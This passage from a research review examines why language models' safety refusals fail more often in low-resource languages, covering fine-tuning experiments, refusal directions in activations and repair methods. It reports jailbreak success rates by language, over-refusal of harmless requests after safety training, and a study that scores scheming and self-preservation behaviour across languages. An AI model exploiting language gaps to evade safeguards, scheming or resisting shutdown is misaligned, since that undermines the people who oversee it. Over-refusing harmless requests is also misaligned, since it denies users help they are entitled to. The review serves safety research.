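| Model | Unsafe help before, English / other | Unsafe help after, English / other | Harmless requests refused after, English / other |
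|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.3% / 21.5% | 1.5% / 4.3% | 10.3% / 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% / 15.9% | 0.7% / 1.7% | 6.4% / 14.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.5% / 10.3% | 2.4% / 3.0% | 10.2% / 13.4% |

All three models learned to refuse harmful requests in other languages, including Olmo, which had the narrowest pretraining. But Olmo also began to refuse more than a quarter of harmless requests outside English, up from 2.7 percent, while its rate in English stayed the same. It seems to have learned to refuse requests that look a certain way without being able to tell reliably which were harmful. The pretraining explanation predicts this kind of failure, because telling harmful requests from harmless ones requires a good understanding of the language. On the second set of requests, Olmo again refused far more harmless requests in other languages than in English (20.2 percent compared with 6.0),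 but Llama had a smaller difference than Apertus, whose pretraining was broader. The pattern is therefore clear for Olmo, but the difference between languages doesn't reliably shrink as pretraining gets broader across all three models.

Because the developers' earlier safety training could have influenced these results, the team also applied the safety data directly to base models and tested them on the 315 requests from Deng and colleagues. In the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), the rate of unsafe replies ranged from 1.1 percent for Qwen3.5 to 4.4 percent for Olmo. It was 2.0 percent for Llama and 2.3 percent for Apertus, so the much larger non-English share in Apertus brought no visible advantage.

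These experiments are not a controlled test of pretraining, because the models differ in architecture, tokenizer and total training data as well as in language mixture. The fine-tuning in the table also differed in size, using a sample of 400,000 examples for Llama and Olmo and the full set of about 2.3 million for Apertus.

### Is safety data needed in every language?

Sixteen of the tested languages had no examples in the safety data. After fine-tuning and a further round of preference training, unsafe help in those languages fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent for Apertus and from 16.0 to 2.1 percent for Llama, close to the results for languages that had examples. Refusals can therefore spread from other languages, so a lack of safety data in a language can't fully explain the safety gap. This fits the idea that the problem lies in how languages are linked.

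Safeguards don't carry over equally well to every language. Apertus still gave unsafe help 9.7 percent of the time in Zulu and 6.9 percent in Hausa, neither of which had safety examples. In Yoruba and Amharic, which had them, its rates fell from 26.7 and 31.8 percent, respectively, to just over 1 percent. Safety examples in the language itself seem to matter a great deal for these African languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly concludes that safety knowledge from high-resource languages doesn't carry over reliably to other languages without some training data in them.

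In Amharic, however, Olmo's rate of unsafe help rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent after the extra training, even though the safety data included Amharic. Olmo may have learned to write usable Amharic from this training without learning when to refuse. If so, safety data works only when the model already has a minimum command of the language.

Results from another model suggest that safety training data may not need to include distant languages at all. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on it. This version gave no unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, while 4.3 percent of the original model's replies were unsafe. They don't report how often it refuses harmless requests, so it may simply refuse too much.

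Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that the safety gap comes from weak links between prompts and safeguards rather than from a failure to understand the prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harm can often still be detected inside a model that fails to refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds only weak connections between low-resource prompts and the model's English safety representations, but describes this evidence as correlational.

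### How much could be measurement error?

The choice of judge can change the measured gap. When Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-score replies, agreement with the main judge about unsafe help (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in low-resource languages for one judge, and from 0.59 to 0.42 for the other. For Apertus, the gap between translated and English requests was 4.1 points under the main judge and 3.5 under the second, but under the third, English requests drew slightly more unsafe help.

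Measurement could therefore explain a gap of a few points, but it is a poor explanation for Olmo's 20-point gap or for the drop in Yoruba from 26.7 to 1.2 percent, where the same judge scored both versions of the model.

### Correlations across languages

Most of the remaining evidence compares languages within existing models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested several models in ten languages and found a rank correlation of −0.70 between general accuracy in a language and the rate of unsafe replies. This fits the idea that weaker comprehension of a language leads to fewer refusals. But the languages with higher accuracy probably have more safety data too, which could also explain the correlation. Anthropic's Sonnet model also departed from the pattern, with English among its least safe languages.

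Safety also doesn't rise steadily with a language's share of the pretraining text. Before its extra safety training, Olmo gave unsafe help 35 to 39 percent of the time in Slovak, Thai and Korean, but only 4 to 6 percent in Welsh, Armenian and Amharic. The rate in French was 8.5 percent. Olmo's Slovak may be good enough to answer a harmful request but not to identify it as one to refuse, while its Welsh may be too weak for a useful answer. If so, adding pretraining text in a language could at first make the model less safe in that language.

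Attack success rates can also differ widely between two languages with the same "low-resource" label. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, after preference training, Qwen 2.5 7B had an attack success rate of 97.5 percent in Swahili and 6.7 percent in Javanese. Similarity to Indonesian may explain the low rate in Javanese, but a rate so close to 100 percent in a single language could also indicate a scoring problem.

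### The scheming study

A July 2026 workshop paper extends the question from refusals to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model acts out a scenario with the model under test and another scores the conversation. The scores run from 1 to 10, and higher means more of the behaviour. These are the averages over five behaviours, with self-preservation shown separately:

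| Language | Average score | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.06 | 1.0 |
| English | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 2.63 | 3.4 |
| Arabic | 2.64 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 2.65 | 2.6 |
| Vietnamese | 3.16 | 4.4 |

The four other languages score 34.2 percent higher on average than English and Chinese, but the difference is only 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. About half of the difference comes from self-preservation, and without that category the gap shrinks to about 18 percent. The self-preservation averages could all have come from just five conversations per language. Some of the other behaviours, such as encouraging a user's delusions, aren't necessarily scheming.

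Truong and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which a behaviour appeared in at least one language. Dropping the rest, which scored 1 in every language, raises all the averages and the percentage difference. They report a p-value of 0.039, but their test treats the 30 combinations of language and behaviour as independent, and scores from the same language aren't. English and Chinese have the two lowest averages, but a test that shuffled whole languages could not give a p-value below 1 in 15, or about 0.067, because there are only 15 ways to pick two languages out of six.

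Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3's language shares, so the team inferred from reports on related models that English and Chinese make up most of the data. That is probably right and agrees with Takase and Honda's estimates. But it sorts the languages into only two groups, which is too few to show that scheming "scales" with coverage. Takase and Honda also estimated that Qwen3 saw about three times as much English as Chinese, yet the two languages have almost the same score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every conversation, and it may be stricter in some languages than in others. The team checked ten scores per language by hand and found them reasonable.

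English and Chinese probably dominate Qwen's post-training as well, so even a solid correlation here wouldn't show whether pretraining or post-training was the cause. The study is a reason to test for deception in more languages, but it adds little evidence that pretraining is responsible.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have varied the language shares in pretraining and then given every model the same safety training. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still described pretraining coverage and safety-training coverage as "distinct, untested mechanisms".

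Such an experiment would need a set of models trained on different amounts of text in certain languages. The researchers would choose those languages at random from a larger group, so that the amount of text isn't correlated with similarity to English. They would keep all other text the same, except for extra English given to the models with less text in the chosen languages, to equalise the total amount of training. Each model would then go through two versions of safety training, one in English only and one with examples in every language. Native speakers would write or check those examples to avoid the translation problem in the study by Shen and colleagues.

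If too little pretraining text in a language causes the gap, the gap should shrink as the amount of text grows, and safety examples in that language should help little where text is scarce. If a lack of safety data causes the gap, those examples should close it however much pretraining text there is. If more text narrows the gap even when safety training is only in English, and models trained on less text understand the requests equally well, the text probably helps by linking that language to English. The researchers would have to count harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies separately, and also test harmless requests.

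Researchers would need several pretraining runs per mixture to separate the mixture's effect on the safety gap from chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models with 1 billion parameters from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes and gave each one the same safety training twice. They compared which jailbreak prompts got past each model. The correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between different recipes. So rerunning the pretraining changed which prompts got through almost as much as changing the data did. A language gap averaged over many prompts may vary less between runs, but one run per mixture would still not be enough.

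The models would also have to be large enough to understand the requests, which makes the full experiment expensive. A cheaper version could start from one base model and continue its pretraining with different amounts of text in the chosen languages. Researchers could also use two copies of English with separate tokens, as Schäfer and colleagues and Gaber and colleagues did. They could vary the share of the second copy, teach refusals only in the first, and convert the replies back into ordinary English for scoring. This would avoid errors from translation and from judging unfamiliar languages, but it would leave out the differences in grammar and culture between real languages.

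## Where refusal breaks down inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the two failures need different fixes. Researchers try to tell them apart by examining the numbers the model computes between reading the request and writing the reply.

### Activations and layers

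A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 and Gemma 2 9B has 42. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the layer adjusts that list using information from the preceding tokens. Like a word's representation, an activation can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions.

Some studies only measure activations, for example to check whether harmful and harmless requests produce different ones. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Other studies intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether its replies change. Only an intervention can show that a pattern in the activations affects behaviour.

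### Shared middle layers

Many multilingual models seem to handle text in three phases. According to *LASA* (2026), the early layers group texts by language. The middle layers group them by meaning, so that a request lies close to its translations. The late layers group them by language again, as the model prepares its reply.

One explanation is that the model converts everything into English in its middle layers, because English dominates its training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by varying the share of English. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, and the other four languages split the rest evenly. They trained another model on equal parts of those four languages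 and no English. The tokenizers were trained on equal amounts of text in each language, so they weren't built to favour English.

The team then trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers using only a few active units at a time. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word's meaning or a particular language. They scored how multilingual each feature was:

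*H*(*f*) = −Σ_l *p_l*(*f*) log *p_l*(*f*)

Here *p_l*(*f*) is the share of feature *f*'s activity that occurs in language *l*. The team rescaled the result to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. So a model doesn't need English, or any other dominant language, to develop shared middle layers. But as the English share grew, the overlap between the other languages' features and English features rose from 77 to 84 percent.

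This seems to conflict with the results of Schäfer and colleagues, whose models built separate structures for two equally common copies of English. However, those copies had no tokens in common, while real languages share names, numbers and punctuation. Shared tokens also helped facts cross between languages. A high score is also easy to get, because a feature that responds to commas would count as fully multilingual. Harrasse and colleagues therefore traced which features led to particular predictions, and again found clusters shared by several languages in the middle layers.

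When the team switched off one language's features in the late layers and switched on another's, words in the second language became much more likely. When they fine-tuned a model to improve its Arabic, Chinese or German, the late layers changed most. This suggests that models have more trouble turning shared content into output in weaker languages than getting input from those languages into the shared layers. The 4-layer models in the study didn't have the three phases, though Llama 3.2 1B did. None of the models trained for the study had any safety training, so the results can't show whether refusals pass through the shared layers.

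Shared layers can also carry information about which language the text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. By contrast, Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that the accuracy of a language probe in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, fell from 99.6 percent in an early layer to 40 percent in the middle, then recovered to 96 percent. Random guessing among the six languages tested would give 17 percent. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are fairly language-neutral and that information about the language builds up in the second half of the model.

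These results rule out a strict division between layers that carry information about the language and layers that don't. They don't rule out meaning shared across languages, because an activation can encode both meaning and language, as in the arrangement Bafna and colleagues used for their proof. The pretraining mixture can also affect the shared part. In controlled experiments, *Double Trouble* (2026) found that a second training language changed the positions of English concepts relative to one another inside a model.

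### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in a model's activations has a strong influence on whether it refuses an English request. To find it, researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests, average those for a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Both averages come from the same layer and the same position in the prompt. The further a request's activation lies along the resulting direction *r*, the more it resembles the harmful examples.

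Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction found in one language works in others. They translated the requests into 13 languages and ran them on models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Removing the English direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals in the other languages, as did removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai. Adding a direction increased refusals, and in most languages the models then complied with almost no harmful requests. Because these are interventions, they are good evidence that the languages share part of the mechanism behind refusals.

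Yoruba was the exception. The models already complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction to Gemma lowered its compliance rate only from 58 to 28 percent.

If the languages share a direction, it needs explaining why refusals fail more often in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English, which leaves a weaker signal. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap:

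| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests complied with | Llama, separation | Gemma 2 9B, harmful requests complied with | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

The evidence for this part of the argument is correlational, and the table only partly supports it. By silhouette score, both models separate harmful from harmless requests best in English. But Llama scores higher in Yoruba than in German, even though it complies with harmful requests about 24 times as often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that cluster tightly without being well separated from harmless ones. That may be right, but it also means the score is a poor guide to whether a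 model will refuse.

### Universal by degrees

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B. In English, this model complied with 4.9 percent of the harmful requests and had a separation score of 0.36. The table shows the results for the new languages, including what happened when Ivanova added the English direction:

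| Language | Complied with, normally | Complied with, English direction added | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

The English direction restored nearly all refusals in Belarusian and about half in Bashkir and Tajik. So Yoruba isn't a special case, and the mechanism is at least partly present even in Bashkir and Tajik, the two weakest languages.

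Ivanova also tested directions found in the new languages by removing them and counting how many refusals disappeared. Raw compliance rates are misleading here, because a model that already complies with 92 percent of requests in Tajik has only 8 points left to rise. Ivanova therefore calculated the change as a share of the room available:

Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before)

where *c* is the compliance rate. A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and 0 means no effect. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one in most languages. The Tajik direction scored 0.00 in Tajik itself. The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 in Bashkir, which means that the model refused more often without it.

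Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25 to 72 percent in Belarusian and from 5 to 33 percent in English, so it must contain part of the shared signal. Tajik is therefore an exception to Ivanova's conclusion that directions from strongly misaligned languages, where the model rarely refuses, don't reliably affect refusals in any language. The results better fit Ivanova's other conclusion, that universality is a matter of degree.

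The choice of layer also matters. At the layer Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.01, where 1 means two directions match and 0 means they are unrelated. But the Bashkir signal lined up better with English in later layers, and the Tajik signal in earlier ones, so a study that measures only one layer could miss a signal that exists elsewhere. All these results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages tested.

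### The case for a failure to act

The main dispute is whether models lack a usable signal of harm in low-resource languages or have one and fail to act on it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue for the second explanation. They extended Wang and colleagues' requests to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl. The six low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1 percent, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

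On average, three models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in the middle group and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. Between the high- and low-resource groups, the refusal rate dropped most for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 85.6 to 28.8 percent, and least for Gemma 2 9B, from 94.5 to 70.3 percent. The models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they weren't refusing at random.

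The team computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. In several languages, the model refused few harmful requests even though the scores separated them well from harmless ones.

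The scores were lower in low-resource languages. A harmful request in Khmer might score higher than nearly every harmless Khmer request and still fall short of the level at which the model refuses in English. If so, raising the score should bring refusals back. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction in increasing amounts, refusals returned in many cases, but low-resource languages needed more of it. This intervention makes the argument convincing, because the probe result alone is a correlation.

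They then turned the finding into a repair that involves no retraining of the model. A small classifier reads the activations and decides whether a request is harmful. If it is, the system adds the direction, and if it isn't, the system takes the direction out, to avoid needless refusals. The team first trained the classifier on high-resource languages alone, then recalibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages:

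| Model | Original | High-resource data only | With 64 local examples | Remaining failures where the classifier missed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50% |

With examples in the target language, the models refused 67.2 percent of harmful requests and 12.7 percent of harmless ones. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test stayed about the same, and replies took at most 2.2 percent longer. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came without any examples in the target language, which suggests that those languages had a usable signal. Llama got worse until it had such examples.

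A third of harmful requests still got through, for reasons that differed between models (last column of the table). In Gemma, the classifier had nearly always classified the request as harmless, so better calibration could help. In Qwen, it had usually classified the request as harmful, but the model answered even after the direction had been added, so a weak score can't be the whole problem. The repair also helped much less in some languages than in others. In Llama, refusals of harmful requests rose from 41 to 64 percent in Sinhala but only from 21 to 33 percent in Yoruba.

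Kompella and Mahajan reached a similar conclusion for Sarvam-30B. They compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones in English and five Indian languages. In the middle layers, the harm directions of English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The English direction was longer, at 37 units compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, so English requests produced a stronger signal. When the researchers added the harm direction throughout the model's reply, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length produced refusals for about 13 percent of the harmful requests.

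They also suggest why the shared signal might get lost. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, and in its middle layers, harmful requests in English and the Indian languages go to many of the same experts. The overlap there is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it drops to 0.03 by the last layer, about what chance would give. If each language has its own experts for writing the refusal, one language's experts could be poorly trained while the others work well. The evidence linking routing to failed refusals is correlational, because the team didn't test the link by changing the routing.

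### The case for a weak connection

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, reports worse results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The team translated questions that a model shouldn't answer, had native speakers correct the translations, and wrote a second version of each question with local references. They then recorded the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these questions.

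For English they computed the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests, *r*_en. For each African language they computed the same kind of difference, *r*_l, and asked how much of the English one it recovered:

retained = 100 · (*r*_en · *r*_l) / (*r*_en · *r*_en)

The dots stand for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If harmful and harmless requests differed in Hausa exactly as they do in English, the figure would be 100 percent. These are the results for the plain translations at layer 16:

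| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10 percent. The local references made little difference, as the directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in every case. The models also gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1 percent. Oppong and colleagues conclude that low-resource requests mostly don't reach the safety mechanism the models learned in English.

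The paper describes this evidence as correlational, since the experiments didn't change any activations. It also warns that tokenizers break Amharic into so many pieces that the activations may be distorted for reasons unrelated to safety. The evidence also lacks a comparison language. Llama refuses harmful requests in German almost as reliably as in English, so the same measurement in German would have shown whether a low figure goes with failed refusals. Without it, we can't tell whether 5 percent is unusually low or typical of any language other than English.

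### Whether the two studies measure the same thing

Both results can hold at once because the two studies measure different properties. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores within one language. The retained percentage depends on the size of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and on whether that difference points the same way as in English.

Suppose harmless requests in English score 0 on average, harmful ones score 10, and the model refuses anything above 5. In a low-resource language, harmless requests also average 0, but harmful ones average 0.5, with a typical spread of 0.2 around each average. This language retains 5 percent of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests, and the model refuses nothing. Yet a harmful request would score higher than a harmless one about 96 percent of the time. Aziz and colleagues would find a clear signal of harm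 in this language, Oppong and colleagues would find that almost all of the English signal was missing, and both would be right. Raising the scores or lowering the threshold would restore refusals.

Oppong and colleagues found negative percentages for Amharic in Llama and for both Amharic and Swahili in Qwen. A negative percentage means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, so the scores would normally separate the two worse than chance. This is harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who tested the same two languages in Llama and Qwen models of similar size and found separation well above chance.

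Several differences in method could explain the conflict. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction, which probably removes some of what is peculiar to English. For each model, they also picked the layer where the direction had the most effect on refusals, while the percentages above all come from layer 16. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik show how much the choice of layer can matter. The studies also took their requests from different collections. They agree that Llama got better results in Swahili. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, it refused 38.6 percent of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 9.8 percent in Amharic.

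On balance, the interventions suggest that many of the failures in these models occur because the models recognise harm but don't act on it, since amplifying a signal can only work if the signal is already there. But a high AUC may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmless requests in that test came from a general collection of instructions, so they differed from the harmful ones in topic as well as in harmfulness, and a score that only responded to words about weapons or drugs would do well. However, the Gemma version of the classifier also reached about 90 percent accuracy on two other safety collections.

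A stricter test uses pairs that differ only in the harmful part. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) applies this test to 18 languages. Probes could still detect harm with an AUC of at least 0.85 in 13 of them, including Swahili, but were close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers. The signal itself may therefore be too poor to act on in the languages with the least text.

### Signals for harm and for refusal

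The studies also use different names for similar directions. Wang and colleagues call the difference between harmful and harmless requests a refusal direction, and Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model's representation of harm can differ from its representation of refusal. They recorded activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the reply begins. At the first point, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the second by whether the model would refuse it, even when a harmful request was accepted or a harmless one refused.

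To test this with an intervention, they added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. A model that treats the request as harmful should say yes, while a model that is merely inclined to refuse should say no. Strengthening the harm direction pushed the model towards yes, while strengthening the refusal direction left its answer at no. The experiments used English requests and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

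Kompella and Mahajan found a similar split in all six languages they studied. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction and largest in the late layers. A model could therefore have a strong harm signal in Tamil and still not refuse.

This complicates the dispute, because Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both measured activations at the end of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there may reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. The low scores in Khmer or Amharic could then mean that the refusal signal is too weak to take effect, rather than that the model clearly recognises the harm and ignores it. The recalibration would work in either case, but the phrase "action failure" implies that the model has recognised the harm, which a measurement at that point can't establish.

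Models seem to differ in how closely their safety signals are tied to language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke down the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B into features, using eight languages from English to Hindi. The languages shared safety features most in the middle layers, but safety features predicted harmful replies best in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late safety features pointed in directions similar to those that mark the language, while in Gemma the two stayed largely separate. The side effects of interventions matched this pattern, and changing safety features could also change the language of the reply.

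Gemma was also the model that kept most of its refusals in low-resource languages in tests by Aziz and colleagues. Three models are too few to establish a link, but a safety signal less tied to particular languages would plausibly carry over better. Other interventions also suggest that languages share some of the mechanism behind refusals. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that switching off pathways shared by several languages harmed refusals more than switching off random pathways of the same size, and *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) links refusals to neurons that English shares with other languages.

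### Requests the model doesn't understand

A model can detect that a request concerns something dangerous without working out what the user wants. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested this on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They correctly identified the goal of 99.2 percent of English requests, but of only 10.0 to 48.4 percent in four lower-resource languages. They gave harmful replies to 71.0 percent of the requests they understood in those languages, close to the 67.9 percent in English. For requests they didn't understand, the rate was 53.7 percent, compared with 63.8 percent in English, and failed answers replaced harmful ones more often than refusals did.

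The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues report don't separate these cases, so some failures to refuse may be failures to understand the request. A stronger refusal signal would hide those failures without fixing them. Aziz and colleagues recommend checking whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a repair. A developer would also need to check whether the model understands the request.

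## How the gap is narrowed and what that costs

Developers can try to narrow the safety gap by adding safety examples in more languages, aiming safety training at the parts of the model that languages share, putting filters around the model, or adding pretraining text. The training that Shen and colleagues tried on Llama 2 did little for low-resource languages, but several newer attempts have cut attack success rates to a few percent. Most of these gains have drawbacks that the attack success rate doesn't measure. A model can score well by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, replying in English, or writing nonsense, and researchers have seen all three.

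### Safety examples in more languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes an experiment on how many languages safety data needs to include. The team used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that had lost most of their refusals because other developers had deleted the refusal direction. They taught the models to refuse again through preference training on harmful requests, where a refusal was the better reply and an unsafe answer the worse one. They did this with four datasets drawn from the same 12 European languages.

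The table shows results for the six languages that the paper treats as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The last column averages the published figures for each language.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe help, 70B | Unsafe help, 8B | Replies in the user's language, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 68.7% | 59.0% | 84% |
| English only | 2,889 | 9.1% | 3.3% | 49% |
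| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 69% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 64% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.8% | 6.0% | 70% |

In the larger model, using only English data worked worst. The rate of unsafe help was still 20 percent in Slovenian and 14 percent in Slovak, and the average was 9.1 percent, about twice the 4.4 percent of Meta's own chat version. Using data in all 12 languages nearly closed the gap, but that set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

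The results for the smaller 8B model look very different. The paper describes the balanced data as best for both models, but in its figures that data was the worst of the four for the 8B model in these languages. English data alone did nearly as well as any of the others.

The last column suggests why. After training on English alone, the 8B model replied in the user's language only about half the time, while the 70B model did so almost always. The small model was probably switching to English, where its new refusals were strongest. The team didn't test this, but their other runs partly support it. An 8B model trained only on French refusals replied to Slovak requests in Slovak 8 percent of the time and gave unsafe help 2 percent of the time. One trained only on Italian replied in Slovak 79 percent of the time and gave unsafe help 25 percent. One exception is the model trained on Lithuanian,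 which hardly ever replied in Slovak but still gave unsafe help to Slovak requests 12 percent of the time. Switching also doesn't explain why the balanced data did worse than the high-resource set, since the model replied in the user's language about equally often after training on either.

The same training also damaged ordinary replies. A refusal in English may be good enough for someone writing in Slovak, but an English answer to a harmless question is much less useful. The team gave the models simple harmless tasks, such as writing a polite request, and had another model rate the results from 1 to 5. In the six languages, the 8B model's average score for correctness fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after the English training and to 1.71 after the balanced training. The 70B model's score fell from 4.15 to 3.48 and 3.31 respectively. Scores on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam changed by less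 than half a point on average, so a developer who checked only that exam would have missed the damage.

All the training examples were refusals, which may be part of the problem. The team didn't measure over-refusal, but training on refusals alone does little to teach a model when to help.

### What large-scale safety training costs

Neuwinger and colleagues used a more careful mixture. By weight, refusals made up about 10 percent of their fine-tuning data, and helpful answers to harmless requests, many worded like harmful ones, made up 16 percent. The rest was general instructions. After supervised fine-tuning, they added a round of preference training in which the model chose between its own replies. In about nine tenths of those comparisons, the request was harmless and a helpful answer was marked as better than a refusal.

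The next table shows results for three chat models. The safety figures are averages over many languages, and the mathematics test, GSM8K, is in English.

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help, original | 10.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% |
| Unsafe help, after both stages | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Harmless requests refused, original | 10.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless requests refused, after fine-tuning | 13.4% | 14.1% | 28.4% |
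| Harmless requests refused, after both stages | 6.3% | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| Mathematics, original | 63.3% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics, after both stages | 51.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |

Safety improved a lot in every model, including in the languages without any safety examples.

Mathematics scores fell by 12 points for Apertus and more than 15 for Llama, but the safety examples are probably not the main cause. When the team trained base models on the safety data alone, without the general instructions, four of the five kept or improved their mathematics scores. The newer Apertus model went from 67.6 to 66.8 percent with the safety data alone, and to 58.0 percent with the full mixture. The original Apertus lost about 5 points with either dataset. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data is to blame. If they're right, a developer who mixes the same safety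 examples into its own post-training could avoid much of this loss.

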